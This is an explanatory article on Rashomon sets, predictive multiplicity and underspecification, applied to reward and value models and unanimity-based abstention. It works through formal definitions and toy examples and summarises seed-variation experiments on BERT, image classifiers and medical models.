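# Rashomon sets and underspecification as a source of disagreement among value models

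## Background: equally good models, learned values and rules that require agreement

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that fit a dataset about equally well. Even when the fit is good, two models in the set can make opposite predictions about cases unlike those in the data.

This matters especially for value models, which are learned functions that give outcomes or actions a score meant to express how good they are. AI developers already use such scores to decide which outputs a system should learn to produce. A lender eventually finds out whether a model was right about who would repay a loan, but there is no such check on a score for how good an outcome is. So when several value models fit the same human judgements but disagree on a new question, it is hard to say which one to follow. A cautious designer may therefore want a system that acts only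 where all of them agree. How often such a system would act, and how well, depends on where the models agree and why they disagree elsewhere.

### Training and testing

Here, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's record or a piece of text, and returns a prediction. The developer chooses a class of candidate models, such as all linear equations in five variables or all settings of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A training algorithm then searches that class for a model with low loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the recorded answers. Because a flexible model can memorise its training examples, the developer also measures performance on data kept out of training, which is called held-out testing.

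Such a test supports only a fairly narrow claim about a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract about aggregate performance on future cases from the training distribution, the population that supplies both the training data and the test data. Cases from that population are familiar, and cases it rarely or never produces are novel, or off-distribution, such as scans from a new type of machine or a request that nobody had made when the developer collected the data. Even for familiar cases, the test measures only average performance, and two models with the same average loss can make mistakes on different cases.

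### The Rashomon set

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of a violent incident. The statistician Breiman (2001) borrowed it in *Statistical Modeling* for cases where many different equations in a class reach about the same minimum error. His simplest example is a regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three possible equations of this kind, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He had found the same effect in a small neural network, where 100 training runs from different random starting weights ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also quotes an earlier warning about the effect from a 1989 statistics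 textbook.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a form that one can calculate with:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the model class and $f$ a model in it. $Z$ is a case with its correct answer, drawn at random from the training distribution, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the benchmark, which might be a flowchart that a hospital already uses. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of extra loss the analyst will accept. The set contains every model in the class whose average loss exceeds the benchmark's by no more than $\epsilon$. Some papers, such as *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), measure the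 tolerance from the best model in the class. The difference is small because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, any other benchmark from the same class gives a set that contains the one measured from the best model.

A larger model class gives a larger Rashomon set if the benchmark and tolerance stay fixed, since every model that qualified before still qualifies. The class also determines whether researchers can inspect the whole set. For linear models the set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution, and for sparse decision trees (short flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) algorithms can list every member, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Researchers can't inspect the whole set for neural networks, so they have to work with a sample. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, list the usual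 ways to get one, including retraining with a new random seed, retraining on resampled data and perturbing a trained network's weights.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is a matter of judgement. At zero, the set keeps only models that match or beat the benchmark. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue for a positive value because a model that is slightly worse on the available data may perform better once deployed. They advise choosing $\epsilon$ so that the set probably includes the model that would perform best after deployment.

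Then there are the data. Nobody knows the average loss over the whole training distribution, so an analyst with $n$ cases computes an empirical version of the set from the average over those cases. Fisher and colleagues prove a bound on how far this can mislead. Suppose that on any single case the loss of a model and the loss of the benchmark differ by at most $B$, and let the analyst widen the tolerance to

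$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For any chosen characteristic of a model, such as the score it gives to a particular new case, the range across the widened empirical set covers the range across the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra tolerance is about 0.027 with 10,000 cases and about 0.003 with a million. More data from the training distribution therefore reduces uncertainty about which models belong to the true set, but it does not shrink that set, because membership depends only on a model's average loss over that distribution.

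### Set, conflict and procedure

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and found that the Rashomon set is also called the "set of good models", "set of competing models" and "$\epsilon$-level set". These synonyms are harmless, but writers sometimes also use "Rashomon set", "predictive multiplicity" and "underspecification" for one another, which is more confusing because the terms refer to different things. A Rashomon set is a set of models, predictive multiplicity is a kind of conflict between them, and underspecification is a property of a training procedure.

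Predictive multiplicity means that models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions on individual cases. Marx and colleagues illustrate it with linear classifiers and 100 cases. Each case has two yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, and each classifier uses one straight line, predicting "yes" for the cases on one side of it.

| Features (25 cases each) | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
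|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

No straight line gets more than 75 of these cases right, and each of the four models gets exactly 75. Yet any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on any case. A Rashomon set can also have many members but no predictive multiplicity on the data. Two models may rely on different features and still give the same answer for every recorded case, so their answers diverge only when those features are no longer correlated.

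Underspecification is a property of the whole training procedure, from data to finished model. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for preferring one. This becomes a problem if the models differ in behaviour that will matter later, because nothing in the procedure selects for that behaviour. Which model the developer gets may then depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run.

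A large Rashomon set does not by itself make a procedure underspecified. Membership in the set does not depend on the algorithm that searches the model class, and an algorithm strongly biased toward certain models might reach nearly the same member every time. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the optimiser, the part of the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, as one of the choices that determine where in the set training ends up. Usage of "underspecification" varies. Jain and colleagues, for instance, apply it to data that contain too little information for a model to learn anything general.

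### Reward models

The most common value models today are reward models, networks that developers train on human preferences or ratings to score an AI system's outputs. Annotators see a prompt and two possible responses and mark the one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. To connect those numbers with the annotators' choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

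$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$. On the right, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable weights $\phi$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. If $y_1$ denotes the response that the annotator chose, the training loss is the average of $-\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$ over all the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen response a 73% probability of being preferred, and 1.31 if it gave the rejected response that probability. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward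 Modeling* (2026) presents this ranking objective as the standard one.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that developers who use this formula assume annotators' choices arise from a true reward function that nobody can observe, which the trained reward model approximates. Developers can use the reward model to choose among responses, by drawing $n$ responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n). They can also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds data filtering and automated evaluation to these uses. In all of them, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen.

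Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the proportion of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models agree with the annotated preferences 94% and 84% of the time on two versions of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The definition of a Rashomon set applies to reward models unchanged. If $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $Z$ is a pair of responses with the annotator's choice, the set contains every reward function in the class that predicts the annotators' choices nearly as well as the benchmark model does.

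### Admissible sets and the unanimity rule

An admissible set consists of the candidate value models that the available evidence does not rule out. A Rashomon set of reward models is one way to build it, but the two sets can differ. A candidate might predict preferences very well and still fail a separate safety test, or the model class might be too narrow to include some views that reasonable people hold.

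Under a unanimity rule, a system acts only when all members of the admissible set agree on the same choice. Let $V$ be the admissible set and $a_0$ the status quo, which is what happens if the system does nothing. The system takes action $a$ only if $v(a) > v(a_0)$ for every $v$ in $V$, and otherwise does nothing. A system that answers questions abstains when the members disagree, perhaps by passing the question to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers.

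Suppose there are three candidates, each of which scores the status quo at zero. A proposal with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 goes ahead, but one with scores of 9, 8 and −0.1 does not. Only the sign of each score matters, so nobody has to decide how much one candidate's points are worth in another's. If at least one candidate is correct, the rule never chooses an action that is truly worse than the status quo. However, a single candidate can block any proposal by scoring it below zero.

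Softer versions of the rule exist for ordinary predictors. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, send a case to a human expert when a group of equally accurate models is not consistent enough about it. Their test combines the margin by which the group favours one answer with how much the predictions shift under small changes to the input. They separately track two kinds of error, sending an expert a case that the models had right and letting a wrong prediction through. A unanimity rule over value models involves the same trade-off, except that there may be no expert who knows the right answer.

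### Underspecification as an explanation of disagreement

Put together, these ideas yield an explanation of why candidate value models disagree and of what the disagreement does to a cautious system. It consists of four claims:

1. The data leave a set. Many value models fit the available human judgements about equally well, and the training procedure could return any of a large number of them.
2. The members of the set agree on familiar cases, because low loss there keeps their answers close to the recorded ones.
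3. They split on novel cases, where low loss on the training distribution puts little or no limit on their answers.
4. A unanimity rule therefore stalls on novel cases. It acts on familiar ones and falls back on the status quo, or abstains, when something new comes up.

The second claim holds only if the models' losses are low as well as equal. The four classifiers in the table tie exactly, but because each is wrong a quarter of the time, they still disagree across the familiar cases. The third claim is about how trained models behave, and only experiments can show how far they diverge. The fourth claim follows from the third only where that divergence affects the choice of action. Candidate models can give an action very different scores and all still rank it above doing nothing.

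## Why equally accurate models agree on familiar cases and can split elsewhere

If two classifiers give different answers to the same case, at least one of them is wrong. Accuracy therefore limits disagreement. If model $f$ is wrong on a share $a$ of the familiar cases and model $g$ on a share $b$, then

$$P(f \neq g) \le a + b$$

Two models that each have 5% error on familiar cases can differ on at most 10% of them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call this the triangle inequality for classification error. It holds for any labels, so error can be measured against annotators' recorded choices instead of true answers.

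When there are only two possible answers, the share of cases on which models with error rates $a$ and $b$ disagree is $a + b - 2c$, where $c$ is the share that both get wrong. Disagreement is highest when they never make the same mistake. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) gives the full range, from $|a-b|$ to $a+b$ for error rates below one half. So two models with the same error rate might agree on every case or differ on twice as many cases as either gets wrong.

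Early reward models ranked roughly 30% of response pairs in the wrong order, so two such models could disagree on up to 60% of pairs. That bound is uninformative, because two models that answered at random would disagree on only 50%. The best recent reward models have 94% and 84% accuracy on the two versions of RewardBench, so two models that accurate could disagree on at most 12% and 32% of pairs, respectively. Actual disagreement may be much lower if their errors overlap, and some overlap is likely. For example, when an annotator accidentally clicks on the wrong response, every good model is counted as wrong about that pair. Value models can therefore agree on familiar cases either because they make few errors or because they make the same errors.

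Unanimous agreement is harder to reach in larger groups of models. If 100 models judge 100 cases and each is wrong about a different case, every model is 99% accurate and any two differ on only 2% of the cases, yet there is no case on which all 100 agree. Kalai and Kanade (2021) likewise warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a system which abstains wherever the training data leave the answer open may abstain on every case, even if the new cases come from the training distribution.

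### When the cases change

Suppose now that the cases come from a new distribution, and that no case is more than $M$ times as frequent there as in training. This also applies to the cases on which $f$ and $g$ differ, so their total share can grow by a factor of at most $M$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(f \neq g) \le M \cdot P_{\text{train}}(f \neq g) \le M(a+b)$$

The theory of distribution shift often assumes a limit of this kind. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), for example, bases its main analysis on one, where a factor of 1 means no shift. But such a limit soon stops constraining disagreement as $M$ grows. Two models with 2% error each can differ on up to 20% of the new cases when $M$ is 5, and on all of them when $M$ is 25.

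No finite $M$ exists for regions that the training distribution doesn't cover. Kalai and Kanade call such regions blind spots, and mention lung scans with signs of COVID-19, which cannot appear in training data from before 2019. Two models that make no errors in training may differ on every case in a blind spot. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) uses an extreme example in which the training distribution consists of a single case. No learner can then guarantee few mistakes on arbitrary other cases unless it is allowed to abstain.

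Most real shifts are a mixture. For these Kalai and Kanade use a quantity $D_k$, the total probability of new cases in excess of $k$ times their training frequency. Adding that excess to the earlier bound gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(f \neq g) \le k(a+b) + D_k$$

If 90% of the new cases are familiar and 10% lie in a blind spot, two models that each err on 2% of familiar cases can disagree on at most about 14% of the new cases. Most of that comes from the blind spot, where they could disagree on every case.

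None of these bounds depends on the model class, but models from a narrow class can agree well beyond the data. Suppose every candidate model answers "yes" above some age, and the training data place the cut-off between 40 and 41. All the candidates then agree about 95-year-olds, even if nobody in the data was over 60. They agree only because every model in the class has this form, and they could all be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues measure this effect with a divergence, defined as the largest change in the disagreement rate of any pair of models in the class between the old distribution and the new one. Developers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers for the new cases. If the class is flexible enough to contain models that match in training and differ everywhere else, the divergence takes its maximum value and the resulting bound is uninformative.

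### A value model with two features

A class does not have to be flexible for its members to come apart, however. Consider value models that score a situation by a weighted average of two features:

$$v_w = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2 = x_2 + w\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Let $x_1$ be people's reported satisfaction and $x_2$ their actual welfare, on the same scale. The only unknown is the weight $w$. In the training data, people who are doing well mostly say so, and the two features are almost equal. The gap $x_1 - x_2$ averages zero, with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.1.

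Suppose the weight with the lowest squared error is $w^* = 0.5$. Another candidate's score differs from the best one's by $(w - w^*)(x_1 - x_2)$, so its extra loss is the average square of that difference:

$$(w - w^*)^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01\,(w-w^*)^2$$

Random noise in the recorded scores makes no difference here, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss. With a tolerance of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every $w$ within 1 of the best value, from −0.5 to 1.5.

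| Case | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Gap | Score at $w=-0.5$ | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=1.5$ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 5.15 | 0.2 |
| Novel | 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The novel case could be a policy that punishes people for complaining, so that everyone reports perfect satisfaction while their welfare drops to nothing. One candidate model rates this policy three times as high as the best-fitting model does. Another rates it below zero, which would be enough to veto the policy under a unanimity rule if the status quo scores zero.

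A designer could reasonably exclude the candidates at the ends of the range, which count either welfare or satisfaction as bad, by keeping only weights between 0 and 1. This halves the spread at a gap of 10, but the set still contains one candidate based only on reported satisfaction and another based only on welfare. The tolerance would have to fall below 0.0025 to exclude those two.

More generally, with tolerance $\epsilon$ and a typical training gap of $\sigma$, the spread at a gap of $d$ is

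$$\frac{2\,|d|\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\sigma}$$

A developer can make the spread ten times smaller by reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 or by making the typical training gap ten times larger. A small share of cases with large gaps is enough for the second option. If one training case in a hundred had a gap of 10 in either direction, the average squared gap would rise from 0.01 to about 1, and the spread at a gap of 10 would fall from 20 to about 2. But somebody has to think of such cases beforehand and score them correctly. If the two features are exactly equal throughout the training data, every weight fits equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help.

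The example also shows how value models can agree closely on familiar cases even if none of them predicts the recorded scores well. For squared error, write $L(f)$ for the average loss of a model. Simple algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 = 2L(f) + 2L(g) - 4L\!\left(\tfrac{f+g}{2}\right)$$

In a convex class, the average of any two models is also in the class, so the average's loss cannot be lower than the best model's. If the losses of $f$ and $g$ are both within $\epsilon$ of the best, the average squared difference between the two models is therefore at most $4\epsilon$, however noisy the data. Here that limit is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.2, and the two extreme candidates in the table reach it exactly. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models from a non-convex class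 can disagree even after training on the same dataset if the training process is partly random.

Nearly equal features occur in real genetic data. Polygenic risk scores are linear models that predict a trait from a person's genetic variants, many of which almost always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues took the variants associated with pressure inside the eye, grouped them into 129 clusters and built 1,000 models, each with one variant from every cluster. They trained the models on 82,309 British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on 14,898 participants classed as non-British. A model's performance on one group was only weakly correlated with its performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). Choosing the variants by a standard method gave slightly better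 predictions than choosing them at random for British participants, but no better predictions for the rest.

### An epidemic and a wide neural network

D'Amour and colleagues also work through two theoretical cases. One is an epidemic model that divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

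where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two parameters separately.

Take a growth rate of 0.1 per day. It fits a disease with $D = 1$ day and $\beta = 1.1$, and equally one with $D = 20$ days and $\beta = 0.15$. The two forecasts separate once the supply of susceptible people starts to run down. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is

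$$1 - \frac{1+\ln R}{R}, \qquad R = \beta D$$

which comes to about 0.4% for the short infection and 30% for the long one. In their own simulation D'Amour and colleagues likewise found forecast peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

The data came from the same equations as the model, so the model class was correct and one of the candidates was exactly right, but the training algorithm could not identify it. The pair of parameters it returned depended on its starting value of $D$. More precise counts from the same early weeks would only pin down the growth rate, so epidemiologists narrow down $D$ with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

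Models of chaotic systems such as the weather also split, but for a different reason. Small differences between their forecasts grow exponentially with time, so even almost identical models can come to disagree. Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting*, argue that the number of models that remain close to the best therefore shrinks exponentially as they forecast further ahead. Forecasters can later discard the models that got the weather wrong, but developers of value models usually have no later outcome to check against.

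D'Amour and colleagues' other theoretical case is a neural network with one hidden layer. The algorithm draws the first layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the second layer. When the network has more hidden units than there are training cases, many settings of the second layer fit the data perfectly, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest weights. For very large networks and datasets, the researchers calculate that any two random draws lead to practically the same average squared error $R$ on familiar cases. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of two such networks on a case, the average squared difference between their predictions is

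$$\mathbb{E}(e_1 - e_2)^2 = 2R - 2\,\mathbb{E}(e_1 e_2)$$

The mean squared difference between two networks' predictions would be zero if they always made the same error and $4R$ if they always made opposite ones. It is close to $2R$ over a wide range of network sizes, so the errors of these equally accurate networks are nearly uncorrelated.

The networks can perform very differently when the inputs shift. Each network responds slightly to directions in the input that are unrelated to the correct answer, and these directions depend on its random first layer. The researchers chose one network and added the same small vector, pointing in one of these directions, to every input. That network's risk (its average squared error) roughly tripled, while the risk of networks with other random weights hardly changed. Because the researchers picked the shift to hurt one network, the result proves that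 such shifts exist but gives little evidence of how often they occur in practice. That evidence has to come from trained networks. The result also suggests that, if errors really are this independent, comparing the networks would reveal which one is failing.

### Measuring conflict in a Rashomon set

Marx and colleagues define two measures of conflict, both relative to a baseline model $f_0$, normally the one that the developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one other member of the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single other member. For $n$ cases,

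$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the models differ and 0 otherwise. The only difference is the order of the average and the maximum. For ambiguity, a different model may supply the conflict on each case, so it is never smaller than discrepancy. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two members drawn at random differ on a randomly chosen case.

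The table below shows how four models do on ten yes-or-no cases. Two models disagree about a case whenever one is right and the other is wrong. Model A is the baseline.

| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Cases 6–10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 10% |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | 10% |
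| C | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | 10% |
| D | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

At a tolerance of zero, the set contains A, B and C. Any two of them differ on two cases, so discrepancy and pairwise disagreement are both 20%. Ambiguity is 30%, because the three models do not all agree on cases 1, 2 and 3. Raising the tolerance to 10 percentage points adds D, which differs from each of the others on three cases. Discrepancy rises to 30%, pairwise disagreement to 25% and ambiguity to 50%.

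Ambiguity is the measure to watch for a system that abstains whenever the models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that ambiguity equals the share of cases on which such a system abstains, so coverage in the example falls from 70% to 50%. Published figures should be compared with care, because papers describe ambiguity differently. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes it as the average disagreement between the baseline and the set. Taken literally, that would make the figure with all four models about 23%.

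These definitions count changes of label, but value models return scores. For numerical predictions, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* counts a conflict only if the prediction can change by at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a baseline weight of 0.5, the two-feature value model has an ambiguity of about 5% on familiar cases, if their gaps are normally distributed, and 100% on cases with a gap of 10.

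A larger tolerance never removes a model from the set, so ambiguity and discrepancy can only rise or stay the same. Average pairwise disagreement can fall if the new members resemble the old ones. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. The example reaches this limit both times. When the baseline is inaccurate, its errors account for most of the limit and the tolerance for very little.

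Actual conflict can be well below that limit and still be substantial. The best linear model Marx and colleagues found for predicting whether US defendants would be arrested again was wrong about 33% of the time. At a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit on discrepancy was therefore 66%, and the actual discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity was 44%, so the choice among nearly equal models affected the prediction for almost half the people. Across their eight datasets, all made up of familiar cases, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

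Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict in data from prisons in Catalonia. Two models drawn at random from their pool of 78 gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. High accuracy cannot explain this agreement, because the scoring models used to start the search were wrong on about 35% of the test cases. At that error rate, their worst-case formula would allow an average disagreement of about 46% among 78 models. The models gave quite different weights to the same features, but they agreed because their errors largely overlapped. The conflicts mostly involved people whose scores were close to the cut-off. As the researchers raised the tolerance from one to five percentage points, the guaranteed agreement kept falling but the observed agreement stayed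 high.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. They allowed only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score, and they searched for models with similar error rates across groups. They also examined only a sample of the Rashomon set, which can miss some of the conflict. Marx and colleagues tested how much sampling can miss by training 1,100 linear models with varied settings on the US arrest data. Those models showed an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while an exact search of every linear model within the tolerance found 44% and 17%. An exact search isn't feasible for neural networks, so researchers have to measure conflict in a sample, which probably understates the conflict in the full set.

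## Experiments with models that differ only in their random seed

Researchers train the same model many times, changing only the random seed, to find out how far equally accurate models diverge on novel cases. Models that score about equally well on held-out data count as members of one Rashomon set. The researchers then run a stress test, an evaluation on cases chosen to measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not.

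D'Amour and colleagues use several types of stress test. Some compare a model's performance across subgroups, some shift the whole distribution (for example, by adding simulated snow to photographs), and some change one detail of an input that should not affect the answer. They then check whether stress-test scores vary more than scores on the ordinary test, whether the ordinary scores predict them, and whether the differences are systematic. If ordinary scores predicted stress-test scores, the models would not really be equally good, and a developer could pick the most accurate one.

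A low average score on a stress test does not by itself show underspecification, because every run may fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure when the training data reward the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the doctor had but the photograph lacks, in which case the most accurate model for those data has to use the ink. Every well-trained copy would then fail on unmarked skin. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model could reach the same accuracy without the wrong feature, and the seed may determine whether a given model relies on it.

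Under a unanimity rule, value models with a structural fault would all endorse the same bad action and the system would take it, whereas underspecified models would disagree and the system would do nothing.

### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers pretrain it on general text and then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

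On ordinary test pairs, every copy had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies agreed on 93% of the pairs on average, although with their error rates they could have disagreed on up to about 32%. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Each pair had two possible wrong answers, so copies that were all wrong may have chosen different ones. A rule of answering only when all 100 agreed would therefore have covered between 66% and 72% of the pairs.

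The stress test targeted the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This is often true in the training data, so a model can do well there by assuming it always is. The table shows results for four of the test's 30 categories, including three in which the assumption gives the wrong answer.

| Category | Does the first sentence imply the second? | Shortcut | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
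|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, implied | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | right | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | wrong | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | wrong | 4% | 76% | 41% |
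| Passive, not implied | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | wrong | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects depended heavily on the seed, as underspecification would predict. But when a passive sentence made the shortcut fail, nearly every model got nearly every pair wrong. Someone who looked only for disagreement among the 100 models would have missed that failure. The training data may not be its only cause, since the models also shared BERT's pretrained weights.

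In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks. They took the ten copies that did best on the shortcut-breaking pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joins in the first three-quarters of the network reduced accuracy only slightly. Later joins reduced it a good deal if the two copies came from opposite groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. This difference showed up on ordinary test data, so it may be possible to detect that models have learned different rules without any novel cases. However, Brown and colleagues already knew which copies belonged to which group and did not try to sort them automatically.

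### Images, stereotypes and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to a wider range of systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier already trained on another image collection. The BiT copies differed in their seeds and in how their starting weights were drawn. In the table, the number in brackets is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

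| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average. Most of that drop was common to all the copies, and they typically differed by much less. But the copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which would do best on pixelated ones.

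Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Much of the increase probably comes from the copies making more mistakes of every kind. The disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the error rate on both sets of images for ResNet-50, and about half for BiT.

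The medical imaging tests were smaller. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on ordinary test images. There were only 287 such images, but a statistical test suggests that the small sample does not explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weak. Its accuracy varied more than expected for one of four skin types (p = 0.03), but with four tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

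For language tasks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining as well. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave the models sentences that mention one person by profession and also someone else, where the wording settles which of them the pronoun refers to. They measured how closely each model's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between different types of model. Accuracy hardly predicted which models followed the stereotype (a rank correlation of 0.08), much as the genetic risk scores' performance in one population hardly predicted their performance in another. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each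 other, so some of the variation came from pretraining.

Their last case is a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 copies, with five seeds for each of three network designs, then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant. Performance fell and varied more across the copies. Two copies that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions in response to the altered records, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary records. The training data evidently did not force the models to rely on the time of day, which counts against a structural explanation.

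### Sampling noise

A test set is a sample, so equally good models can get different scores by luck. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that luck accounts for nearly all the variation between seeds in ordinary test scores. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. But the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of those images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

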